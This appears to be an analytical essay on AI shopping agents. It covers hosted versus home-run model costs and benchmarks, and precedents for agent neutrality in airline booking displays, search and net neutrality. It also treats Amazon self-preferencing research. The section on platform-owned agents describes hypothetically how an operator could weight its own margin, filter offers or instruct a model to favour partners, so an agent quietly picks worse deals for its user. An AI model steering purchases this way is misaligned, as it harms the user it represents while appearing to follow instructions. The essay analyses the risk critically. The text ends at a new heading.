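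Faster machines cost more. In Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*, a Mac Studio priced at about $12,300 finished a set of agent workloads in just under half the time of a $10,000 computer much like the DGX Spark. Tom's Hardware's *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (2026) reports that a memory shortage led Nvidia to raise the price of the original DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in early 2026.

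$4,999 would pay for nearly 21 years of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month. Buying such a machine just for shopping makes little sense, though someone who already owns one for other work would pay little extra.

Renting a model for OpenClaw costs much less up front than buying hardware to run one. *WildClawBench* (2026), a test of long and varied agent tasks, put the average cost at $1.29 a task for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 62.2%, and $0.20 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 43.7%. The price of the cheaper DGX Spark would cover almost 3,900 tasks at $1.29 each.

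Home users also still depend partly on a platform company, because Qwen comes from Alibaba, which runs marketplaces. Alibaba can't change a downloaded copy, but it trained the model and decides whether to publish the next one.

### How well a home-run agent works

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant comparison, tests six models on a simulated computer built for one fictional person. The computer has thousands of emails and payments and 17 working imitations of popular sites, including an airline, a holiday-rental site and a bank. The 184 tasks are based on requests from OpenClaw users. Some require the agent to infer a habit, such as how much the person usually tips, which is close to the problem of filling in a default when the user hasn't stated a preference.

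Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic hosts, fully completed 55.4% of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, an open-weight model that a well-equipped home computer can run, completed 7.6%, and a smaller Qwen model completed 2.7%. With partial credit, the larger Qwen model scored 42.5% against Claude's 81.8%, so it often got partway through a task. But a half-finished booking has little use, and may be worse than none if the agent has already paid. Of the tasks that involved seven or more applications, Claude completed 36% and the Qwen models completed none.

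*RealClawBench* (2026) found a smaller but still large gap on tasks from developers' OpenClaw sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 65.8% of the time, while two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, trailed the top models by more than 20 points.

Better software around the model can close much of the gap. In *WebChallenger*, Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026) paired an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters with a program that breaks web pages into sections, remembers how each site works and handles common jobs such as filling in forms. The model completed 58.8% of 165 web tasks with this program, up from 19.4% with a basic one. On the 46 shopping tasks among them, it succeeded 56.5% of the time, against 60.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in the same program, a difference of two tasks. On 300 tasks across 136 real websites, it succeeded 51% of the time.

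Software also affects the running cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on the researchers' own hardware with several agent programs. The model completed the job in ten of twelve configurations, but the most expensive configuration cost 139 times as much as the cheapest. The paper tested only one software task, so the ratio may be quite different for shopping.

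Hosted models have also improved. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% on OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, but live websites remain harder. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fully passed only 32% of 25 everyday tasks, which included comparing products and getting a travel insurance quote. Users who pay for a strong hosted model therefore still have reason to check its work before it buys anything.

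For now, an agent run at home suits a technically skilled person who wants help with simple, repeated purchases and will approve each one. A request such as the Lisbon flight is riskier if the agent has to search the user's diary, email and past bookings for missing details. WebChallenger also has to click through a website's pages to map the site before its first task there, and a shop that blocks outside agents could stop it at that stage.

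## The demand for neutral agents and its precedents in airline booking, search and internet access

A shop can make even a capable outside agent useless by blocking it, and an agent that is allowed in may favour whichever seller pays its operator. People who call for agent neutrality have both problems in mind, but they often don't separate the platform's duty to give agents equal access from the operator's duty to rank sellers equally.

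An arrangement can satisfy one demand and fail the other. If an airline opened its booking system to every agent, an agent that earned commission on that airline's tickets could still recommend them first. A marketplace could also bar every outside agent while its own agent ignored fees and advertising, in which case customers would get an unbiased ranking but could not choose which agent produced it.

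### Neutrality and loyalty

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon also tells her agent never to book the airline that lost her suitcase last year. An agent that obeys is loyal, but it isn't neutral in the ordinary sense because it treats one airline worse than the others. It still respects equal ranking as defined here, because its operator gains nothing from the exclusion. If a competing airline had paid the operator to exclude that airline, the same list of flights would breach equal ranking.

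A neutral agent can still serve its user badly. One that always buys the lowest fare treats every airline alike, but a passenger with a suitcase will overpay if the baggage fee makes that ticket the most expensive. An agent that picked at random among flights under €200 would also be impartial, but it would ignore which flight suited the user best.

Kapoor and colleagues call an intermediary neutral if it passes everything along regardless of content, which people don't want from a representative. But they expect user-controlled agents to still need a matchmaking service to find sellers. Neutrality makes more sense for that service than for the agent, because a loyal agent can apply its user's preferences to a neutral list but can't consider offers the list leaves out.

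Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), a US bill, would require agents to act transparently and in the user's best interest. It would also let users of large platforms appoint such an agent to shop there on the same terms as the users themselves.

An agent can be loyal to its user without ranking sellers equally when two offers suit the user equally well. If two flights to Lisbon have the same price, times and conditions, the agent can pick the one that pays its operator more without harming the user. But the airline that doesn't pay loses the sale, and if this happens often enough, it may drop the route or start paying and raise its fares. Equal ranking therefore protects sellers and future buyers from a harm that loyalty to the current user doesn't prevent.

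### How airlines ordered the travel agent's screen

US regulators dealt with a similar problem forty years ago. In the mid-1970s the airline industry discussed building a joint reservation system for travel agents, but United and American pulled out and each built its own, according to *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990). Travel agents used terminals connected to American's Sabre or United's Apollo. Both systems also listed other airlines' flights, because a system with only one airline would have been of little use.

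By the mid-1980s, 43% of US travel agencies, by revenue, used the Sabre reservation system and 27% used Apollo. These figures come from *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), in which the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, heard United's challenge to new rules on these systems. The court explained one method of bias with a hypothetical customer who wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00, and United has an identical one at 12:25. A fair system could rank the flights by their distance from the requested time, which is 0 minutes for Frontier and 25 for United. But if United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, Frontier's score becomes 30 and United comes first.

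The travel agent could still see the true departure times, but the screen fit only eight flights. Methods like this could push a more convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only after pressing a button. Owners also left out some competitors' flights and fares that many customers would have wanted, according to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004).

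The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned biased displays by airline-owned booking systems in 1984. It also required the owners to charge other airlines nondiscriminatory booking fees and to share, at a reasonable cost, the data their systems produced. A later version of the rule, *Display of information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, allowed a system to rank flights by any feature of the service, such as journey time, if it applied the same criteria to all airlines and routes. The system could not use any factor directly or indirectly related to an airline's identity. Anyone could ask for the criteria, the weight of each one and the specifications its programmers had used.

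### What changed after the 1984 rules

Biased screens brought the owners extra passengers because travel agents tended to book one of the first flights they saw, but the size of the gain is disputed. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, discusses a 1983 analysis for United which estimated that United's revenue would rise by 13% if a travel agency used Apollo instead of another airline's system. United replied that about half of this was business it would otherwise have lost to a competitor's system. GAO thought the evidence too weak to settle the matter, and noted that both sides' estimates for the period after 1984 were arbitrary adjustments of older figures.

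A government study then produced better numbers. In *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, Rezendes (1988) told Congress that, according to the owners' analyses, a reservation system raised its airline's revenue by 9 to 24% before the rules and by 9 to 15% afterwards. A separate Department of Transportation analysis put the later gain at 12 to 40%. These ranges are too wide to show exactly what the rules achieved, but they suggest that much of the advantage survived the ban on biased screens.

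The Department of Transportation (1988) attributed the remaining gain to a "halo effect", the extra passenger revenue an airline receives because of its ties with the travel agents who use its system. Travel agents also had practical reasons to favour the airline that owned their system, which had better information about the last seats on that airline's flights and could issue boarding passes for them.

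An AI purchasing agent now does the work of both the reservation screen that listed flights and the travel agent who chose among them. It might choose an airline more often because the airline's data are fresher or its checkout fails less, even if nobody has paid for a higher ranking. An airline that gives better data only to agents it favours can influence their choices without changing their ranking criteria.

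To comply with the rules on fees, United and American charged every airline the same, which more than tripled booking fees for some airlines and lowered them for others. Rezendes reported that the average fee was about double the cost of providing a booking. A platform that had to admit every agent on equal terms might likewise charge all of them too much.

### A biased ranking without airline names

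A later change to Apollo's displays helped its owners without explicitly penalizing competitors. It allowed connecting flights, which large airlines often ran through their hubs, to appear above flights that made one stop without a change of plane. For example, Apollo could list an Alaska Airlines one-stop flight from Seattle to Burbank well below connecting services that left as much as an hour earlier and arrived later.

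Alaska estimated that the display would cost it $15 million a year. The Department of Transportation (1997) examined complaints that the change helped United and Apollo's other main owners, and then tightened the rule. Systems now had to either give significant weight to total journey time or prefer flights without a change of plane.

The episode shows how hard it is to enforce equal ranking with a list of forbidden factors. Apollo's criterion referred to a type of flight, and some passengers may have preferred the connections. But it lengthened many travellers' journeys and benefited Apollo's owners. A purchasing agent could have a similar bias if it gave extra weight to "reliable sellers" and its operator defined reliability by membership of a programme that sellers pay to join.

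### Why the rules lapsed, and what remains

By the time the rules came up for renewal, US airlines had sold all their stakes in the reservation systems, which removed the main reason for regulating the systems. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites and could refuse to give a system their cheapest online fares unless it lowered its booking fees. The Department of Transportation therefore let most of the rules expire on 31 January 2004 and kept the ban on display bias only until 31 July.

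The department did this even though it expected some bias to return. Several system operators openly argued that they should be free to sell better positions, and the department doubted that customers would notice the bias, since a traveller who missed a better flight would probably assume it had sold out. The Department of Justice had found that the rules against bias worked without significant enforcement problems or harmful side effects, but thought the rules meant to reduce the systems' market power had been ineffective.

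The department also rejected a comparison with supermarkets, which sell good positions on their shelves. It pointed out that shoppers can scan the whole shelf, but travellers never saw the travel agent's screen. Some sellers excluded competing flights instead of just ranking them lower. Priceline, an online ticket seller, had agreed with Delta not to sell competitors' seats on flights to or from Atlanta, Delta's hub.

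Twelve years later, the Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) brought back a weaker rule. It bans undisclosed bias based on an airline's identity, both on websites that show flights to consumers and in systems for travel agents. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), allows a company to favour an airline if the company tells users in a notice at the top of every set of results that the order isn't neutral. Even then, it must rank the flights that best meet the user's selected criteria above the others.

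The 2016 rule accommodates loyalty by letting users choose which airlines to include. A display doesn't become biased when a user excludes the airline that lost her suitcase. The rule covers ranking but not access, so it doesn't require an airline to open its reservation system to anyone or let any particular agent sell its tickets.

Europe's code is stricter about ranking. Its *Rules of Conduct for System Vendors*, which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the European Union, require a reservation system to show airlines' data neutrally and comprehensively. The system may not rank flights by any factor related to the airline's identity, even if it discloses this. A travel agent who shows the system's results to a consumer must also use a neutral display, unless the consumer's stated preference calls for a different one.

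The European Commission proposed in May 2026 to repeal this code and move its provisions into a broader law on booking. The European Parliament's *Multimodal booking* explains that the new law would cover platforms that sell directly to travellers as well as those that serve travel agents. The *Position Paper on MDMS* from A4E, an association of European airlines, accepts that neutral display and open ranking criteria remain valid in theory, but questions their relevance in a market driven by AI.

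That doubt is partly justified. Display rules depend on someone looking at a display, and an agent that buys one flight to Lisbon shows its user no list. The US rule's ban on hidden preferences applies to displays that include more than one airline. If an agent presented a single flight, its operator could argue that there was no such display, even if the agent had compared forty flights in the background. A notice at the top of the results is also useless without results to read. The agent could include the notice in its receipt, but by then it may have bought a non-refundable ticket.

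The principle behind the rules still applies to purchasing agents. An operator can ignore sellers' identities and payments when choosing what to show, whether the purchasing agent returns forty flights or one. Doing so matters more when it returns only one, because a travel agent could at least press a button to see the next screen of flights.

### Search engines and the problem of relevance

Website owners began to make similar demands of search engines in the 2000s. In *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued that search engines had gained great power over what people read and buy without being accountable for it. They thought competition would not fix this because users can't easily judge results they never see. They suggested that a public body could inspect ranking methods in confidence, so search engines could keep them secret from competitors and spammers.

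In *Internet Nondiscrimination Principles*, Pasquale (2008) added that search companies demanded fair treatment from internet providers while resisting similar duties themselves. After Google demoted the British price-comparison site Foundem, its co-founder Adam Raff called for "search neutrality" in *Search, but You May Not Find* (2009). Under this principle, search engines would rank pages impartially and only by relevance.

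James Grimmelmann's *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) argues against that last condition. A search engine exists to put some pages above others, so it can't treat them all alike. Ranking by relevance doesn't solve the problem, because relevance depends on what a particular user wants, which the search engine has to guess. One person who searches for "Lisbon" may want a flight, while another wants a history of the 1755 earthquake. Any change that lifts one website pushes another down, and the owner of the demoted site can always call the new order biased.

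The objection is strong against anyone who wants a single correct ranking. There is no neutral way to weigh a €30 saving against an hour at Beauvais, and any weighting an agent uses will help some airlines and hurt others, even if the agent publishes it.

But equal ranking only forbids the operator from favouring a result for its own gain. It doesn't require the ranking to be correct, and the operator can still judge relevance in any other way. A doctor may have to use judgement in choosing between two drugs, yet we can still object if she prescribes the one whose maker pays her. Grimmelmann's argument does show that outsiders can't prove bias just by pointing to an odd result. They would need to know whether the agent would have made the same choice without the payment.

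Grimmelmann later moved towards loyalty. In *Speech Engines* (2014), he compares a search engine with an adviser who helps people find what they are looking for. He argues that the law should secure users' access to good search engines and make those engines loyal to users, and that websites have no independent claim to a fair position. This view fits a purchasing agent even better than a search engine, because the agent acts on its own advice. But it would give no remedy to the airline in the earlier example, which lost a sale because an agent used commission to break a tie.

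### Google Shopping and the rule against self-preferencing

European law took a narrower approach. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. Google showed that service's results in a prominent box with pictures and exempted it from the algorithms that demoted its competitors. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

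This approach avoids much of Grimmelmann's objection. The Commission had to show that Google held its own service to a different standard from similar services and that this harmed competition, but it didn't have to decide which page was most relevant to someone searching for trainers. The same test could apply to a marketplace's agent that picks the marketplace's own brand of batteries without making it compete on the same terms as other brands.

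The remedy was less successful than the prosecution. Google let competing comparison services bid for places in the shopping box, and had its own shopping unit bid alongside them. Competitors' offers did appear there, but the services had to pay for the places, and a click on a product normally took the shopper to the merchant rather than to the comparison service's site. Competitors complained that they recovered little of their lost traffic, and some sued for damages. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay one of them, Idealo, about €465 million.

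An auction would work even worse for an agent that buys a single product. Several services can win a place in Google's box, but the agent would have only one place to offer, so the highest bidder would get the whole sale. A remedy meant to prevent self-preferencing would then let sellers pay to steer the agent's purchases.

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) turned the principle into a general ban. A gatekeeper, a large platform company that the Commission has designated under the Act, may not rank its own products or services more favourably than similar ones from others, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Commission no longer has to prove harm to competition in each case.

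The Act's definition of ranking suits agents unusually well because it includes virtual assistants and applies even when the service presents only one result. An agent within the Act's scope therefore couldn't escape the ban by hiding the alternatives. But the duty binds only gatekeepers, in the services for which the Commission has designated them, so many independent agents may fall outside it. It also mainly concerns companies favouring their own offers. The requirement of fair conditions might or might not cover an agent that favours another company's hotel in return for commission.

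Early results under the Act are mixed. In March 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Google Search still favoured Google's own services, including those for shopping and travel. Google had by then changed its European search results, and it reported that clicks from its free booking links to hotels' own sites had fallen by as much as 30%. Google has an interest in making the law look harmful, but if the figure is right, fairer treatment of comparison sites took customers away from hotels that sell directly. An agent under a similar rule could satisfy competing intermediaries and still send its user to a more expensive seller.

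### Internet providers and the right to connect

The closest precedent for equal access is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not discriminate among the websites and applications their customers use. In *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination*, Tim Wu (2003) found that cable and telephone companies restricted how customers used their connections, for example by limiting home networks or private links to an employer's computers. He argued that new applications should compete on their merits, because a provider seeking short-term profit might block one that later proved valuable, and inventors would be less willing to build applications that a provider could block.

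Wu would let providers manage their own networks and stop customers from harming them, but they would need a good reason to discriminate against a particular use. If a customer's downloads congest the network, for instance, a provider can limit the customer's capacity without banning a specific application.

US rules have changed several times since then. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission, the national telecoms regulator, banned providers from blocking lawful content, throttling it (slowing it down on purpose) or prioritizing traffic for payment. It repealed those rules in 2017 and adopted similar ones in 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the new rules in January 2025, holding that broadband is an "information service" under US law, so the regulator can't impose a carrier's duties on it. The court relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision requiring judges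 to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to regulators. Some states, including California, have their own net neutrality laws.

The European Union has had a more stable rule. Regulation 2015/2120, which has applied since 2016, requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. They may manage traffic for objective technical reasons, but may block or slow specific services only in limited cases, such as obeying the law, protecting security or dealing with exceptional congestion. The regulation also gives people the right to use the applications and equipment they choose.

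A user-owned agent looks a lot like an application of the user's choice, but the regulation binds internet providers, not websites. A French provider may not block a traveller's agent from reaching an airline's site, but the regulation doesn't stop the airline from refusing the agent access.

### Whether a marketplace resembles a carrier

Wu compared his proposal with fair competition in any privately owned setting, even a retail store, so he saw the principle as applying beyond telecoms. A large marketplace resembles a network in that thousands of sellers reach their customers through it and its owner can profit from shutting out a useful service that others have built.

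*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reaches a similar result from the user's side, proposing that an agent acting for a person should have the same presumption of access as that person, and no more. If anyone can browse a shop's prices, anyone's agent could too, and a subscriber's agent would share the benefits of the subscription. But a person who may not copy a million pages for resale couldn't send an agent to do it. Agents would have to declare whom they represent and the scale and purpose of their activity, but they wouldn't have to prove the person's full identity.

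AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* describes a comparable right proposed by Fradkin and Imas. The agent would work through the user's own browser and login and collect only the data the purchase requires. AEI's strongest objection is that governments would have to override private contracts and make platforms accept outside software. Companies might have to rebuild their systems before anyone had settled the technical standards.

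A marketplace also differs from a carrier in other ways. An internet provider can carry a message without understanding it, so it can use a simple technical test to treat messages alike. A marketplace decides which goods to allow, checks sellers and handles refunds, and it may lose money if an agent orders the wrong thing. Customers can also visit another shop in seconds, while many homes have few broadband providers to choose from.

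Airlines generally have to accept any passenger who pays and follows the rules, but the US display rule leaves them free to choose which agents may sell their tickets. A duty to carry the public has therefore not implied a duty to deal with every intermediary.

The comparison with a carrier works best for a marketplace's basic functions, such as showing a price to a customer's agent or accepting its order. A dominant marketplace could perform these for any well-behaved agent on published terms, much as a carrier does. The comparison fails for ranking, which requires judgements that a carrier never has to make. It is also weak for a small shop, because a customer whose agent can't use the shop has plenty of other places to buy.

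Several details of the net neutrality rules carry over to purchasing agents. A ban on blocking would achieve little without a ban on throttling, since a marketplace could admit outside agents and then give them slow responses or old prices. The exceptions for security and congestion would also need limits, or a platform could cite them whenever an agent threatened its advertising income.

Blocking an agent from a shop does more harm when the agent returns only one purchase, because the user may not know that the shop was left out. Someone who compares shops in a browser notices if a familiar one won't load. An agent that can't enter that shop may buy elsewhere, and its user may assume that it checked everywhere. Equal access reduces the number of these gaps but doesn't tell the user about those that remain. An agent could help by naming the sellers it tried and failed to reach.

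### Whether competition and existing law are enough

Some people oppose special rules for agents altogether. In the 2004 decision, the Department of Transportation set a sensible test for intervention, which requires that a harmful practice is likely, that it would significantly harm consumers, that competition is unlikely to solve the problem, and that the rule is enforceable. Opponents argue that agents are too new for a rule to pass this test. Nobody yet knows which business models will last, they say, and a rule written around today's products might protect the companies that already comply with it.

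Users of AI agents can also switch much more freely than travel agents could. Reservation systems tied their customers to contracts of up to five years, with heavy penalties for leaving early. Rezendes reported that only 1,107 of 24,693 subscribers (about 4.5%) changed systems in 1986. Someone who distrusts an AI agent can cancel a monthly subscription, or keep it and ask a second agent to look for a better flight. A busy travel agent had little time to search several screens, but software can check forty more flights with little computation. If enough people did this, an operator that steered its users would lose business, and even users who never checked would benefit.

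Sellers have bargaining power too. Airlines won lower fees from two reservation systems because they controlled the fares on their own websites. A platform with many competitors has reason to admit agents that bring it customers, even if the law doesn't require it.

Existing law covers some of the worst conduct. If an operator advertises that its agent finds the best deal for the user but secretly has it pick the offer with the highest commission, regulators can treat the claim as deceptive under consumer protection law. They can also use competition law against a dominant company that shuts out competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission took this case-by-case approach when it investigated Google's search results. It closed that part of the case in 2013 because it found that Google could plausibly justify the changes to its results as improvements for users. The European Commission fined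 Google for similar conduct four years later, so the same general principles can give very different protection.

This is a good argument against copying the 1984 rules in full, and a better one against mandatory access to every small shop. It is much less convincing when applied to ranking by agents that already have many users. In 2004 the Department of Transportation expected other sources of flight information to become easy enough to use that they would deter seriously misleading displays. Few travel agents checked such sources regularly at that point. In a 2001 survey, 13% of travel agents with internet access often looked online for lower fares, and another 23% did so occasionally. In 2016, when online comparison was routine, the department still thought it necessary to ban undisclosed bias.

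Competition also works only if somebody compares the agents' choices. Running a second agent can reveal that the first chose a bad flight, but a person who uses an agent to save effort may never think to do this. Deception law has a similar gap, because an agent can pick a worse flight without saying anything false.

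## How platform-owned agents can steer choices users left open

Several flights usually satisfy the same request, so an agent can pick a worse one. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon asks a travel marketplace's agent for a return flight on Friday under €200, and the agent finds three fares that fit. She hasn't said which one to buy, so the agent needs its own rule for choosing.

### Three fares to Lisbon

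One simple rule is to pick the offer with the highest *v* + *k* × *m*. The user's net value, *v*, is what the trip is worth to her minus what she pays. The operator's margin, *m*, is what the marketplace earns from the sale. The weight, *k*, is how much a euro of margin counts relative to a euro of the user's value.

| Fare | Price | User's net value (*v*) | Operator's margin (*m*) | Score at *k* = 0 | Score at *k* = 0.5 | Score at *k* = 1 |
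|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €140 | 60 | 4 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| B | €150 | 52 | 10 | 52 | 57 | 62 |
| C | €165 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 52.5 | 65 |

At *k* = 0 the agent ignores the margin and picks A. Fares A and C tie when 60 + 4*k* = 40 + 25*k*, which gives *k* = 20/21, or about 0.95. Above that weight the agent picks C, so the user loses €20 of value and the operator gains €21. The agent has still followed her instructions, since the flight leaves on Friday, goes to Lisbon and costs less than €200. The agent never picks B, because B scores higher than A only when *k* exceeds 1.33, and by then C scores higher than both.

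The rule somewhat limits the harm to the user. At *k* = 0.5, the agent switches only if the operator gains at least €2 for every €1 the user loses. At *k* = 1, the agent picks whatever is best for the two of them combined. This can still be unfair to the user, who in this example loses €20 for a €1 increase in the combined total.

Now suppose she adds an instruction to pay "at most €20 above the cheapest". C costs €25 more than A, so it drops out. At *k* = 1 the agent picks A, which scores 64 against B's 62. It would pick B only if *k* were above 1.33, and she would then lose €8 instead of €20. An instruction protects her only if it removes an offer that the operator would prefer to sell. Her €200 limit removed none because all three fares were below it.

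The room for steering is the difference in *v* between the best and the worst offers that her instructions allow. An extra instruction that doesn't rule out her best offer can reduce this difference but can't increase it. Each point she leaves open can add to it. If the fare, suitcase, seat and seller are all open, and each has an option that costs her €5 and earns the operator €6, an agent with *k* = 1 will choose all four options, costing her €20 in total.

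Giving the agent more instructions can leave the user worse off. If a traveler asks out of habit to land before noon, she rules out a flight that lands at one o'clock, and she may lose more by missing that flight than she would have lost to the agent's steering.

The agent can also steer before it compares any offers. If the marketplace's search returns only B and C, an agent with *k* = 0 will pick B, and the user will be €8 worse off. An engineer who inspected only the final choice would find no weight on the operator's margin.

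An operator could get a similar effect without writing *k* into the software as a number, by telling a language model to favour partner airlines or by training an agent to increase revenue. The main restraint on the operator is still the risk that she notices and leaves.

### When steering harms the user

Economists studied this problem before AI agents existed. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2011), Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien examined why a business that helps buyers find sellers would make their search less efficient. The business may earn more per visitor by leading people past other sellers first, much as a supermarket might put the milk at the back, even if some visitors then stay away. Diverting customers can also change the prices sellers set, because passers-by respond to prices differently from people who came for a particular shop.

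Shoppers notice when a supermarket makes them walk to the back of the store. A user whose purchasing agent steers her choices makes no extra effort, so she may not be annoyed enough to leave the platform.

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models advisers who weigh their commission against how well a product suits the customer. This is close to the trade-off between *m* and *v*, except that sellers compete by choosing how much commission to pay. An airline that loses sales to C could therefore pay the marketplace more. Commissions aren't always harmful. A seller with lower costs can afford to pay higher commissions, which may direct customers to the more efficient seller. Rules that cap commissions or require their disclosure can therefore sometimes backfire.

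*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, 2019) showed that the effect of bias also depends on how sellers make their money. If a seller earns more per customer by offering a worse deal, such as a higher price, favouring that seller harms consumers. But if a better offer earns the seller more per customer, a favoured seller has reason to improve its offer, and consumers can end up better off than without bias. This might be true of a hotel that makes most of its money from its restaurant and bar, if better rooms persuade guests to stay in for the evening.

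The user's and the marketplace's interests conflict over C, which earns the marketplace €21 more than A but is priced €25 higher. If the marketplace gave her a €20.50 discount on C, each would be 50 cents better off than with A. Steering doesn't hurt her if she would have chosen the highest-margin offer anyway. It is most likely to hurt her when the operator's gain comes from a higher price and she never sees the cheaper offer.

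### Amazon's search rankings

Most of the evidence on platforms that favour their own products comes from search results. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, claiming that Amazon's search results favoured its own products over ones it knew to be better.

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recruited frequent Amazon customers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and the results they saw for about six weeks. The data covered 184 people, 3,019 searches and 228,281 results. Amazon brands such as Amazon Basics made up 1.3% of the results.

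Within the same search, Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products, partly because they tended to be cheaper and have more reviews. Adjusting for price, ratings, delivery, stock and relevance to the search terms reduced the advantage to about four places. Sponsored products, whose sellers pay for a better position, gained between six and seven places in the same comparison. Across several such comparisons, Amazon's brands received 30% to 60% of the boost that sponsored products did.

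Moving a product a few places in search results can matter a lot. In 72% of searches, the shopper never went past the first page, and shoppers saw only about half the products on a full page.

However, Amazon has data on its products that outsiders lack, such as how many people click on them and then buy. If customers often choose Amazon's batteries when they see them, an impartial algorithm might also put those batteries near the top. Waldfogel (2024) warns that a comparison of ranks may therefore not be convincing evidence of bias, even after it accounts for the features researchers can see.

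A change over time partly addresses this problem. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, also by Joel Waldfogel, used more than eight million results from 22 Amazon sites. Amazon's own products ranked 24 places better on average, after accounting for only basic product characteristics, a large advantage compared with those of 142 other popular brands. The gap narrowed shortly after the European Union designated Amazon as a gatekeeper. The quality of Amazon's products is unlikely to have changed that quickly, so the timing suggests Amazon had been favouring them.

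Different ways of measuring self-preferencing can give very different answers. Measuring each offer's visibility across an entire marketplace, instead of its position in single searches, revealed almost no evidence of self-preferencing on three international Amazon sites. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) shows another difficulty by repeating an audit of Amazon by The Markup, a news organisation. Since outsiders can't run Amazon's ranking system, the auditors trained a model to imitate it and examined the imitation. Their model suggested that being an Amazon brand mattered most to a product's rank, but someone who wanted to dispute the audit could choose another imitation and get a different explanation.

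Researchers also disagree about what should count as bias. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if another ranking could achieve a higher weighted sum of benefits to sellers and consumers. Under this definition, an unbiased ranking could still give sellers' profits a lot of weight, so it wouldn't necessarily put the shopper's interests first.

### Do Amazon's shoppers lose?

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, used software to hide Amazon's brands from people shopping on Amazon.com. The shoppers bought similar products instead, and they did not search harder or go to other retailers more often.

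The researchers combined the experiment with an economic model to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Removing Amazon's brands would reduce that surplus by 5.4% in the short run, and by more than 10% in some product categories. About a tenth of the loss would come from other sellers raising their prices. Placing Amazon's brands lower in the results wouldn't help shoppers overall either, because some people prefer those brands and benefit from finding them near the top.

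Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025. Farronato and colleagues say the research was complete by then and that they haven't discussed later changes with him. Boston University and Harvard Business School funded the research.

The result is good evidence that self-preferencing doesn't always hurt shoppers. It is less reassuring when an agent buys on a shopper's behalf, because the shopper can't scroll past Amazon's batteries to another brand. The agent could also choose Amazon's brand for customers who like it and another brand for everyone else, so there would be less justification for favouring Amazon's brand for every customer.

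Amazon's featured offer is a closer precedent for an agent. When several merchants sell the same product, Amazon selects one of them, and the main purchase button buys from that merchant. ProPublica's *Amazon Says It Puts Customers First. But Its Pricing Algorithm Doesn't* (Julia Angwin and Surya Mattu, 2016) compared the featured offers for 250 popular products with the other offers available. About three-quarters of the time, Amazon featured its own offer or one from a merchant that paid for its warehouse and delivery services, even when others charged substantially less. Someone who bought all 250 featured offers would have paid nearly 20% more than the lowest available prices.

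Those prices included shipping. Amazon objected that most of its orders qualify for free delivery, which would make the featured offers look better for many customers. Fast delivery and easy returns may also be worth paying for. But a customer who accepts the featured offer lets Amazon decide whether they are, and Amazon earns money from some of the merchants' delivery choices.

*Rule of Thumb* found signs of a similar pattern in search results, where Amazon seemed to promote products it sold itself over the same products from other merchants. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and that it would display a second offer if the price or delivery was different enough. An agent that completes the purchase by itself would make that second offer useless unless it showed the user both offers before paying.

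### What rankings can't tell us about agents

An agent run by Amazon could favour the products that Amazon's search page favours if it takes its options from the same results, but agents read those results differently from people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that AI agents inspect more listings than human shoppers do and that a low position hurts a product less. Agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page. Position had less effect on their choice when they did more reasoning first.

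A sponsored place near the top of the results may be worth less when the shopper is an agent. But a company that runs its own agent doesn't need to rely on position, because it can write the agent's instructions and control which offers the agent receives.

Public audits of working assistants don't yet address this possibility. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's summaries. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question.

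A confident recommendation that changes from one attempt to the next is poor advice, but it isn't evidence of steering. Because recommendations vary this way, a single odd one proves very little. The audit covered only general assistants, and there seems to be no comparable public audit of a marketplace's own assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, so most of what is known about steering by agents comes from experiments.

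### Agents with a commercial instruction

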